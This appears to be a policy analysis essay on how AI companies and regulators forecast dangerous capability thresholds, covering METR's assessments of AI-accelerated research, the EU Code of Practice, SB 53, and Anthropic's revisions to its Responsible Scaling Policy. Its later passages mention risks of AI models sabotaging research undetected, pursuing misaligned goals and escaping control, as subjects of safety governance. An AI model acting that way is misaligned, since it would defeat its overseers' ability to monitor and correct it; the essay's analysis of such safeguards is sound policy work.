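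Outsiders cannot check that last judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps. The first is that effective compute grows through both software and hardware. Write *s* for the growth rate of software efficiency and *c* for that of training compute. To double the total without speeding up hardware, software has to grow at

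2(*s* + *c*) − *c* = 2*s* + *c*

which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate. With Anthropic's 2024 estimates (4.2-fold a year for compute, and 2.8 × 3 = 8.4-fold for software and later improvements), this comes to 2.7. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Next, researchers need both ideas and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by the square of the software speed-up, or about four- to ninefold. Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold increase, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

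The result depends heavily on the second step. If labour accounted for 70 percent of research progress instead of half, a 2.7-fold speed-up in software would need only about four times the labour, and at 30 percent it would need 27 times as much. The agreement with the staff's own reports is also weaker support than it looks, since the programmers in METR's first trial could not tell whether AI was helping or slowing them down. METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such reports. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions coarse. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

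Growth in code output can overstate how much faster research is going. In a later post, Kwa examined what a rise in Anthropic's code output implies about its researchers. If half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and none of that work can be sped up or skipped, even instant coding would at most double their pace. A reader who works on products reported that a team can now test more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before.

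Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people drew from the assessment. Davidson now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than previously thought, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. For that to happen, a better model has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and the effort has to produce a still better model. The evidence for the first step is good. The evidence for the second rules out only the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent even a doubling, and the shortage might begin to matter later. It is therefore still unclear whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder, and Google DeepMind's model of runaway growth depends on the answer.

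#### Results from real work at other companies

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress would probably rise more slowly than its counts of code and experiments. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) added data on where agents still do badly. Agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They were good at checking training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the systems that run finished models.

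Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from these data that the usual extrapolations are wrong. Naam puts the time horizon on real work, at an 80 percent success rate, at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations imply.

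The gap looks larger at 80 percent success than it would at 50 percent. If a single logistic curve fits both OpenAI's 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes and its 46 percent success on tasks of around three hours, the 50 percent horizon on its real work is a little over two hours, still far below a working week. Some of the remaining difference may come from tasks that no one could have completed, an objection Naam discusses, and Anthropic's models may be ahead of the other two companies' at this kind of work. But other evidence points in the same direction. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

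METR's November update contains a similar result. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

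AI agents can speed up research even with weak judgement. People at these companies still choose what to work on, and an agent that fails half its tasks can save a lot of time if someone can quickly see which ones failed. The evidence from Anthropic therefore fits a large speed-up with people still in charge better than it fits AI that could soon replace the research staff. This is a problem for any framework whose main warning threshold is full automation, because the time available for safety work shrinks as soon as research gets faster.

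The main weakness of all this evidence is that the companies control it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that Anthropic's February risk report depends substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey, none of which is public. OpenAI's figures are more open, but OpenAI still chose what to measure. An outsider who suspects drift in the speed of AI research can seldom prove it without the company's help.

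### How soon an ability spreads

Safeguards on the first dangerous model can delay misuse, but falling costs limit how long the delay lasts. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost halves every 3.2 months, and an attack that needed $10,000 of computing when the first model became capable of it would need $100 about 21 months later.

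The price of some abilities has fallen much faster than average. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At the average rate, it would have fallen about 47-fold in that time.

Price is only one factor in how an ability spreads. A cheap model from a careful developer can have the same safeguards as an expensive one, and it is easier to lower the cost of answering benchmark questions than the cost of completing long projects. But cheaper computing lets more people make more attempts and lets smaller developers offer an ability that only the largest had before. A framework that treats its safeguards as lasting protection for society therefore assumes that other developers will adopt similar ones within a year or two.

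### What outside forecasters expect

Forecasters who have seen the same evidence disagree by more than a decade. Cotra calculates that naively extrapolating the acceleration at Anthropic leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year, but this assumes that each speed-up produces the next. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI improved so quickly at mathematics. But computers can check answers more easily in mathematics than in other fields, so progress there may be a poor guide to progress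 in work that depends on judgement.

The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November. But Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will keep improving quickly but expect its effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. They also see a "growing chasm" between what models can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. The biology trial, in which strong test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory, fits their view. Their view applies least well to AI research, because a company that builds a better model can use it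 in its own research the same day, without waiting for customers, regulators or other industries to adapt.

For a company deciding how early to start on its safeguards, these forecasts differ less than their dates suggest. Erdil, whose median is 2040, still gives a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is little more than two years away. In 2023, Anthropic thought that security against governments might take several years to prepare, so even a company that fully agreed with Erdil would have good reason to start now.

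## 2025 to 2026: laws and codes that ask for dated forecasts

Since August 2025, companies that follow the European Union's code for advanced AI models have had to include forecasts about AI in their own frameworks. Staff can schedule safeguards around these forecasts, so they can have more effect than forecasts published by independent researchers, which nobody has to act on.

### What the EU's code requires

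The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. According to the newsletter article *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, the Code has 29 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the forecasting rule, and Meta did not sign.

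Under that chapter, each signatory must write a framework with "systemic risk tiers", its term for capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can already do. Every signatory must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate when it "will have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its existing models.

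A company whose best model is at tier 2 for cyberattacks has to estimate when it will have a tier 3 model. The word "have" covers models the company never releases, which matters for automated AI research because the danger begins inside the company. The rule also requires a company to always define the next tier of danger. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in March 2025.

The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. A company may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates it produces with other developers. It must justify the result and state its assumptions and uncertainties, so assumptions about pace that earlier frameworks left implicit in a compute multiple or a review cycle should now appear in writing. The company must also use its best efforts to collect relevant evidence after releasing a model.

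If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, the Code requires it to take measures to keep them acceptable before it proceeds. Like OpenAI's 2023 rule on forecasts, the Code does not specify how likely the risks must be to become unacceptable.

The Code also requires little precision. A range of dates such as "between six months and five years" is almost impossible to prove wrong without a probability attached. Signatories don't have to score their old estimates either. The closest requirement is that, when setting safety margins, they must take account of how accurate similar risk assessments have been.

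### How often the forecasts go out of date

A signatory must reassess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. One such reason is that a model is likely to develop materially different capabilities. The reassessment must consider how the signatory expects to develop and use its models over the following year. For its most capable models, the signatory must also send regulators an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, that describes how it expects to develop them over the next six months.

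The early-review clause is valuable because a year is a long time at the recent pace of progress. But the company decides whether it has grounds to use the clause, and a company that has underestimated the pace may not notice that an early review is due.

The experts who led the drafting suggested a longer review cycle for the Code itself. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Time horizons grow about 11-fold in two years on METR's long-run trend, and would grow about 100-fold at the rate METR measured in November 2026.

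The AI Act's compute threshold was already becoming outdated when the Code came out. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, and a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier. The drafters wrote the chapter for between 5 and 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to raise it or base it partly on capabilities.

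The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to demand information, access models or order recalls began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has therefore been able to enforce the duties for only four months.

### California and New York require thresholds without dates

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, came into force on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. They must review it at least once a year and publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year after SB 53. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it in December 2025 made it similar to California's law.

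| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, with at least one not yet reached | Describe how the company sets and assesses them | Similar to SB 53 |
| Framework review | Every 12 months, or sooner if needed | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Publication | Summary for the public where needed to manage the risks, full text for regulators | Framework, with redactions | Framework, with redactions |
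| Estimated date for the next threshold | Yes | No | No |
| In force | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The American laws have stronger publication requirements. Under California's SB 53, the public can read a company's framework, apart from trade secrets and other sensitive passages, and can find out within a month when the company changes it and why. But a developer could comply with the law for years without estimating how close its models are to the next threshold, so the public might not learn that the pace of progress had changed until a model had crossed that threshold.

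### What a useful estimate could look like

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might follow the Code. For each risk, it has blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a given number of months, and for the dates at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. It also has spaces for the justification, assumptions and main uncertainties. METR leaves all of these empty, but its example tiers are specific enough for a company to make the forecasts.

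One tier for automated AI research covers a model that can complete, half the time, realistic machine learning projects that take experts at least 40 hours. Imagine a company making its estimate in January 2026, when its best model was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a time horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the time from that release to the tier is

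*t* = *d* · log₂(40 / 5.3) ≈ 2.9 *d*

The company could take *d* from the trends that METR had published by then.

| Trend | Doubling time | Time to reach 40 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 7 months | 20 months | August 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 12.5 months | December 2026 |
| Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 8.5 months | August 2026 |

The starting point is also uncertain. The middle trend reaches the tier in about 7 months from METR's upper estimate for Opus 4.5 (729 minutes) and in about 16 months from its lower estimate (170 minutes). A company might reasonably have put its 10th percentile at 7 months, its median at 12.5 and its 90th percentile at 20.

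Such a distribution is much more useful for planning than a single date. Suppose the safeguards for this tier take 12 months to build and work began on the day Opus 4.5 came out. The company would finish two weeks before the median date, but it would still have nearly an even chance of finishing late. To reduce that chance to one in ten, it would have to finish in seven months or have started five months sooner.

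METR's November 2026 measurements put the best models' time horizon at about a working week, almost exactly at the median forecast date. The forecast looks excellent by that measure, but it may be too early for the example tier, which is about realistic projects. Agents still do much worse on real research work than on METR's tasks, so the tier could be a long way off.

A company therefore has to specify which result will determine whether its forecast was right. As the biology thresholds showed, the date when a company can no longer rule out a capability and the date when a model has it can be years apart. To plan safeguards, a company needs the first of these dates.

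### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. It is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It contains no estimate of when OpenAI will reach a higher tier in any category, and no mention that such an estimate exists.

The framework has most of what a forecast would need. OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The third cyber tier includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But OpenAI does not say in the framework which tiers its models have reached, so a reader cannot tell which tier a forecast would have to predict next. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets out no tiers.

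OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish material changes within 30 days. It will decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and will not consider an update necessary if their capabilities have not "materially" changed. The Code's exception applies when capabilities have not changed, so OpenAI's is slightly broader. OpenAI's examples of when to run lighter tests are a new model release and a suspected change in risk, and they include no interval in compute or months.

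Even so, OpenAI may well have made the estimates and sent them to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories must give the office an unredacted framework within five business days of approving it. They have to publish only a summary, without sensitive commercial information, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also relies on forecasts, so its staff should be making some.

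Anthropic has also separated its legal compliance from its voluntary policy, under which it publishes Risk Reports. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (Anthropic, 2025) introduced a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other regulation. The announcement lists the framework's risk tiers, mitigations, protection of model weights and response to incidents. It does not mention timeline estimates, although a short announcement could easily omit them.

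Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI must give the AI Office the same estimates, but we cannot tell from their signatures whether they have published any. Google DeepMind was already planning such forecasts in 2024, before the Code requested them.

### Should the forecasts be public?

Publishing the forecasts would let outsiders check them against outcomes. If five companies each published estimates for four risks, there would be 20 forecasts, and about 16 of the outcomes should fall between the forecasts' 10th and 90th percentiles. If only ten did, the companies would probably be overconfident. The test would be limited, because the same surge in progress could make every forecast wrong at once, and some outcomes might not be known for years.

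Revised forecasts would show earlier that progress is departing from what a company expected. Suppose a company's median forecast is that a model will reach the next cyber tier in 18 months. Six months later, if nothing surprising has happened, the median should be about 12 months away. If the company now puts it at 5 months, its staff think progress has been much faster than they assumed, and outsiders can see this before any model reaches the tier. Hospitals, software companies and other governments could use the extra months to prepare.

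Regulators who receive the forecasts privately can make the same comparisons if they have enough staff. In July 2025, the drafters of the Code doubted that the AI Office did. They warned that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the office, and they called for a dedicated foresight unit.

The best argument for keeping estimates secret is that publishing them could help competitors. An estimate and its justification might reveal how much computing power a company plans to use, which training methods are working and when its next model is due. Rivals may also speed up if the estimate is short. Under the Code, the AI Office has to protect confidential information, and signatories acknowledge that what they tell it about future developments may change. Staff might also be more candid in private, since company lawyers would have good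 reason to widen a range that journalists and investors were going to read.

But most of the confidential information is in the justification for a forecast. Publishing only three percentiles would reveal much less, and companies already announce more specific dates when it suits them. OpenAI has a public goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is very close to one of its own danger thresholds. It is hard to see why the corresponding risk estimate would be more sensitive than that goal.

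It is also fair to worry that a company's median forecast could look far more reliable than it is, since biology experts misjudged the virology test by at least five years. However, a wide gap between the percentiles shows readers how unsure the company is, whereas a framework with a fixed interval and no forecast can look precise without revealing any of that doubt.

A compromise would be to publish a combined forecast for the whole industry. Signatories discussed combining their estimates at a taskforce meeting in March 2026, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. This would protect individual companies' plans, but the method of combining matters a great deal. If each of five companies has a 20 percent chance of reaching a tier within a year, the average is 20 percent. If their chances are independent, the probability that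 at least one gets there is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

The companies share methods and suppliers, so their chances are not independent and the true figure would be lower. It would still usually be well above the average, and the public is exposed as soon as the first company reaches a tier. An industry forecast should therefore estimate when the first model will reach each tier. It would be best for individual companies to publish the percentiles and the test that will settle them, and to give the detailed justification only to the AI Office.

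## 2026: Anthropic's new policy and its changing test for automated AI research

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed AI R&D-4, its threshold for a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. But it said that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements that were more subjective than it would like. It had said much the same about Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

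The decision had limited practical effect. For a model over AI R&D-4, the policy required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic's best models already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing the wrong goals. Anthropic had promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the Opus 4.6 report along with its decision. It took the precautions without settling whether the model needed them, as it had with biological weapons in 2025.

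Adding protections as a precaution works only when a company can put them in place quickly enough. The next threshold, AI R&D-5, called for at least ASL-4 security, which Anthropic had expected to take years of planning. A company that is unsure whether its model has crossed that threshold cannot add such protections in a few months just to be safe.

### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. It wrote that the old RSP had succeeded in some respects, since it had pushed staff to build the ASL-3 safeguards and other companies had adopted similar frameworks. But Anthropic also wrote that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. It gave the example of biology, where quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low and laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question.

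Anthropic could deal with this uncertainty in its own products by adding safeguards, but it could not use the uncertainty to persuade other companies or governments to act, which had been one purpose of the thresholds. Governments had also moved slowly on AI safety. A single company seemed unable to reach the highest levels of protection on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes the top level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

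Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The gap is widest for automated research. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that nobody, including teams backed by the most powerful states, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The protections should also hold against the developer's own employees, including the chief executive. Anthropic's own plan here is a list of projects, such as keeping full records of its AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. The company expects to lead the industry but "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

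The new policy has no threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. The nearest equivalent covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, have access to sensitive assets, and are capable enough to make serious sabotage plausible. Anthropic therefore no longer has to decide whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job, a judgement it found hard to make about Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also dropped its fourfold and six-month triggers for a full assessment. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the danger from all its public models and some internal ones and explains whether the benefits justify it. Since July, a report can describe the company's models as of a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. A model that staff start using the day after the cutoff could therefore take up to seven months to appear in a Risk Report. At the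 growth rate METR measured in November, time horizons increase almost fourfold in seven months.

The policy shortens this wait in two cases. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This should catch a large jump, but a series of models that are each slightly riskier than the last is harder to catch, because each comparison requires a judgement about what is "significant".

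### Giving up the promise to stop

Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards are not ready in time. It now argues that pausing could make the world less safe if competitors with weak protections continued, because those competitors would set the pace of development and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

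Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then has to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk before going on, for as long as it keeps its lead.
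- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It then has to match their overall level of protection.

Neither situation includes a close race against a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown, which is when a company is most tempted to go ahead before it is ready. Without a duty to pause, Anthropic depends more on finishing its safeguards on time, so its forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will arrive matter more than they did under the old policy.

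Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 account of if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in a personal post on the day the new policy came out. He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself.

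That is a fair account of what the old policy allowed, but a less convincing reason for changing it in February, since by Anthropic's own description the circumstances for using the exit had not arisen. The best reply is that a company that expects to break a promise under pressure should say so beforehand, while others can still plan around it.

GovAI came to much the same conclusion, preferring honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It valued the Roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. Its main worry was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything to compensate. It left open whether the rewrite would do more good than harm, because that would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how its competitors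 reacted.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was much more critical. Mowshowitz accepted that a company cannot know all of its red lines in advance but thought it a bad sign if it could not name any. On this reading, Anthropic was left with "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models, because the company promises to make a good argument that a model is safe but also judges that argument itself. Mowshowitz was equally unimpressed by the Roadmap's "public goals", which Anthropic distinguishes from commitments.

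Mowshowitz is largely right about releases. The two remaining promises to delay apply only in narrow circumstances, and the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy approve each Risk Report. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on other developers being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve it too, which adds a real but still internal check.

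However, a company can stop without having promised to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), released in April, states explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it. In late November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Outsiders can credit Anthropic for that decision, but they could not have relied on it in advance.

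### The Roadmap and its date for automated research

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety projects with target dates. The company grades its own progress and tries not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists the goals it has completed, changed or dropped, so readers can check how well the company predicts its own lead times. The table combines this archive with the goals that were still open in October.

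| Goal | Target date | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Study the cost of working under extreme security | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved, without matching physical security |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July, according to Anthropic |
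| Check training and models against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that beats outside testers | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record and monitor all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a large set of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open |

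Anthropic did well on the goals that AI could help with. Its automated system for finding jailbreaks beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outside testers had taken weeks or months. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety researchers had hoped for this kind of help, assuming that AI would speed up safety work along with everything else.

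Physical infrastructure was harder. In May, Anthropic postponed its study of extreme security by four and a half months so that staff could work on more immediate improvements. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". By October, it was more optimistic and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. But its prototypes mostly measured how much productivity the company would lose, and it had put off the accompanying physical controls.

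The Roadmap also contains a forecast. In its October edition, Anthropic considers it plausible "as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. The EU's code requires estimates of this kind, which companies seldom publish. But Anthropic gives only the early end of the range, with no probability or median date, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

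Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its goals, except the largest security project, by the time automated research arrives. If it arrived on 1 March 2027, the deadlines for the two January goals would have passed two months earlier, but the security improvements would not be due for another four months. Those improvements are supposed to protect the model weights and the training process, which would be most valuable to a thief at that point. Anthropic may finish early, as it did with the jailbreak system, but the published dates leave no safety buffer.

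In October, the company added a goal to publish, by 15 January 2027, either proposals for how governments could respond to the speed of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to propose any. It warned that automated research could make progress too fast for governance and safety measures to keep up.

### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic revised the RSP four times between February and July. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which now covers a model that can substitute for one of the few hundred specialists such a weapon would otherwise require. The threshold uses a fixed baseline, a world that has only the AI of 2023. Versions 3.1 and 3.4 substantially changed what counts as crossing the threshold for automated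 AI research.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This kept the main idea of AI R&D-5 from 2025. Readers pointed out that a doubling could refer either to how fast AI capabilities improve or to how productive the researchers are. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the former.

The distinction matters because researchers are only one of the inputs to AI progress. Anthropic gives an example in which training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for a total of ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which takes 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth. Doubling the researchers' productivity achieves much less:

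| | Compute | Algorithms | Total | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1× |
| Productivity doubles, and algorithms improve twice as fast | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5× |
| Productivity doubles, but experiments are a bottleneck | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2× |
| Rate of progress doubles | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2× |

The last column compares logarithms because steady growth compounds over two years. The third row assumes, as Cotra's calculation does, that the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour, so doubling the labour makes progress only 1.4 times as fast. In the last row, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as normal, which by the same calculation takes nine times the research labour.

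If staff report in a survey that they are twice as productive, that is therefore not evidence that Anthropic has reached the threshold. By the time the rate of progress has doubled, AI will already be doing much of the research.

Version 3.1 also added a second way to reach the threshold. Anthropic's models reach it if they can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. This is far harder than replacing one junior researcher, and the company may well pass the acceleration test first.

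### When AI only makes up for a slowdown

The acceleration test needs a normal rate to compare with, and Anthropic changed this baseline twice in less than five months.

| Version | Baseline for the doubling | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February) | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" |
| 3.1 (April) | Progress expected without AI's help | "in the absence of significant AI contributions" |
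| 3.4 (July) | The faster of the rate expected without AI's help and the best sustained rate before AI helped much | "the fastest rate of extended progress" |

Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, but chips become scarce and good ideas harder to find, so that without AI it would grow only threefold. AI does enough of the research to keep growth at ninefold. Since 9 is 3 squared, AI has doubled the rate of progress, but a chart of capabilities would show the old trend continuing.

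Under version 3.1, ninefold growth passes the test for speed, because Anthropic compares it with the threefold growth it would expect without AI. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the old trend, so growth would have to reach 81-fold. Version 3.0 would have required 81-fold growth too, if it is read as a test of overall progress.

Anthropic made the July change to settle this question. It decided that the threshold should not count as crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. In that case, there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue, with the slowdown from other causes still cancelling out the help from AI. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps building better AI at an increasing pace. For the same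 reason, Anthropic replaced April's requirement that the trend "could lead to" even greater acceleration with a requirement that this seem likely.

Anthropic has a good case on warning time. A sixfold safety buffer lasts 9.8 months at ninefold annual growth, whether people or AI systems do the research, so safeguards that were on schedule before AI took over much of the work are still on schedule.

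But the situation is more fragile than the chart suggests. If the chip shortage ended, growth without AI would return to ninefold, and AI that still doubled the rate would raise it to 81-fold. The buffer would shrink to 4.9 months even if the models had not improved. Anthropic could act beforehand, because its test covers expected as well as observed doublings, but it would have to foresee the end of the shortage. A constant rate of progress also doesn't show how much the company has come to depend on AI for its research, and a model that does half of the work has many more opportunities for sabotage than one that does a tenth.

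Anthropic's baseline also leaves room for disagreement. The best sustained rate has to cover at least three generations of models, so that one lucky release does not set the standard, and come from a period when AI was not contributing significantly. Suppose the growth rate was ninefold until 2024 and twentyfold for the following year and a half. The threshold is 81-fold if AI was already contributing significantly in that later period, and 400-fold if it was not. The policy gives neither the normal rate nor the date at which AI's contribution became significant, so an outsider cannot work out how close the company is to the threshold.

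Even with good data, the answer can be unclear. METR's central estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, about a doubling, is right at the threshold. In Anthropic's ninefold example, the threshold is 81-fold growth a year, and METR's range of roughly 1.3 to 3 corresponds to growth of between 17-fold and 729-fold.

### How long a finding of low risk lasts

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. In its May review, METR agreed with this conclusion but not with the argument for it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It criticized the staff survey and also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

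METR was reassured by its own tests of the model and by the fact that, three months after the release, nobody had publicly reported that it had automated a key field of research. This is sensible evidence about a model already in use, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release one. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, meaning evidence that changes before the danger arrives.

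The second Risk Report, in August, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Anthropic judged that it had not yet doubled the pace of progress but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic based its case about the danger of misaligned models on eight claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to carry out sabotage undetected. Others concerned how likely the models were to have harmful goals and whether safeguards would stop any that did.

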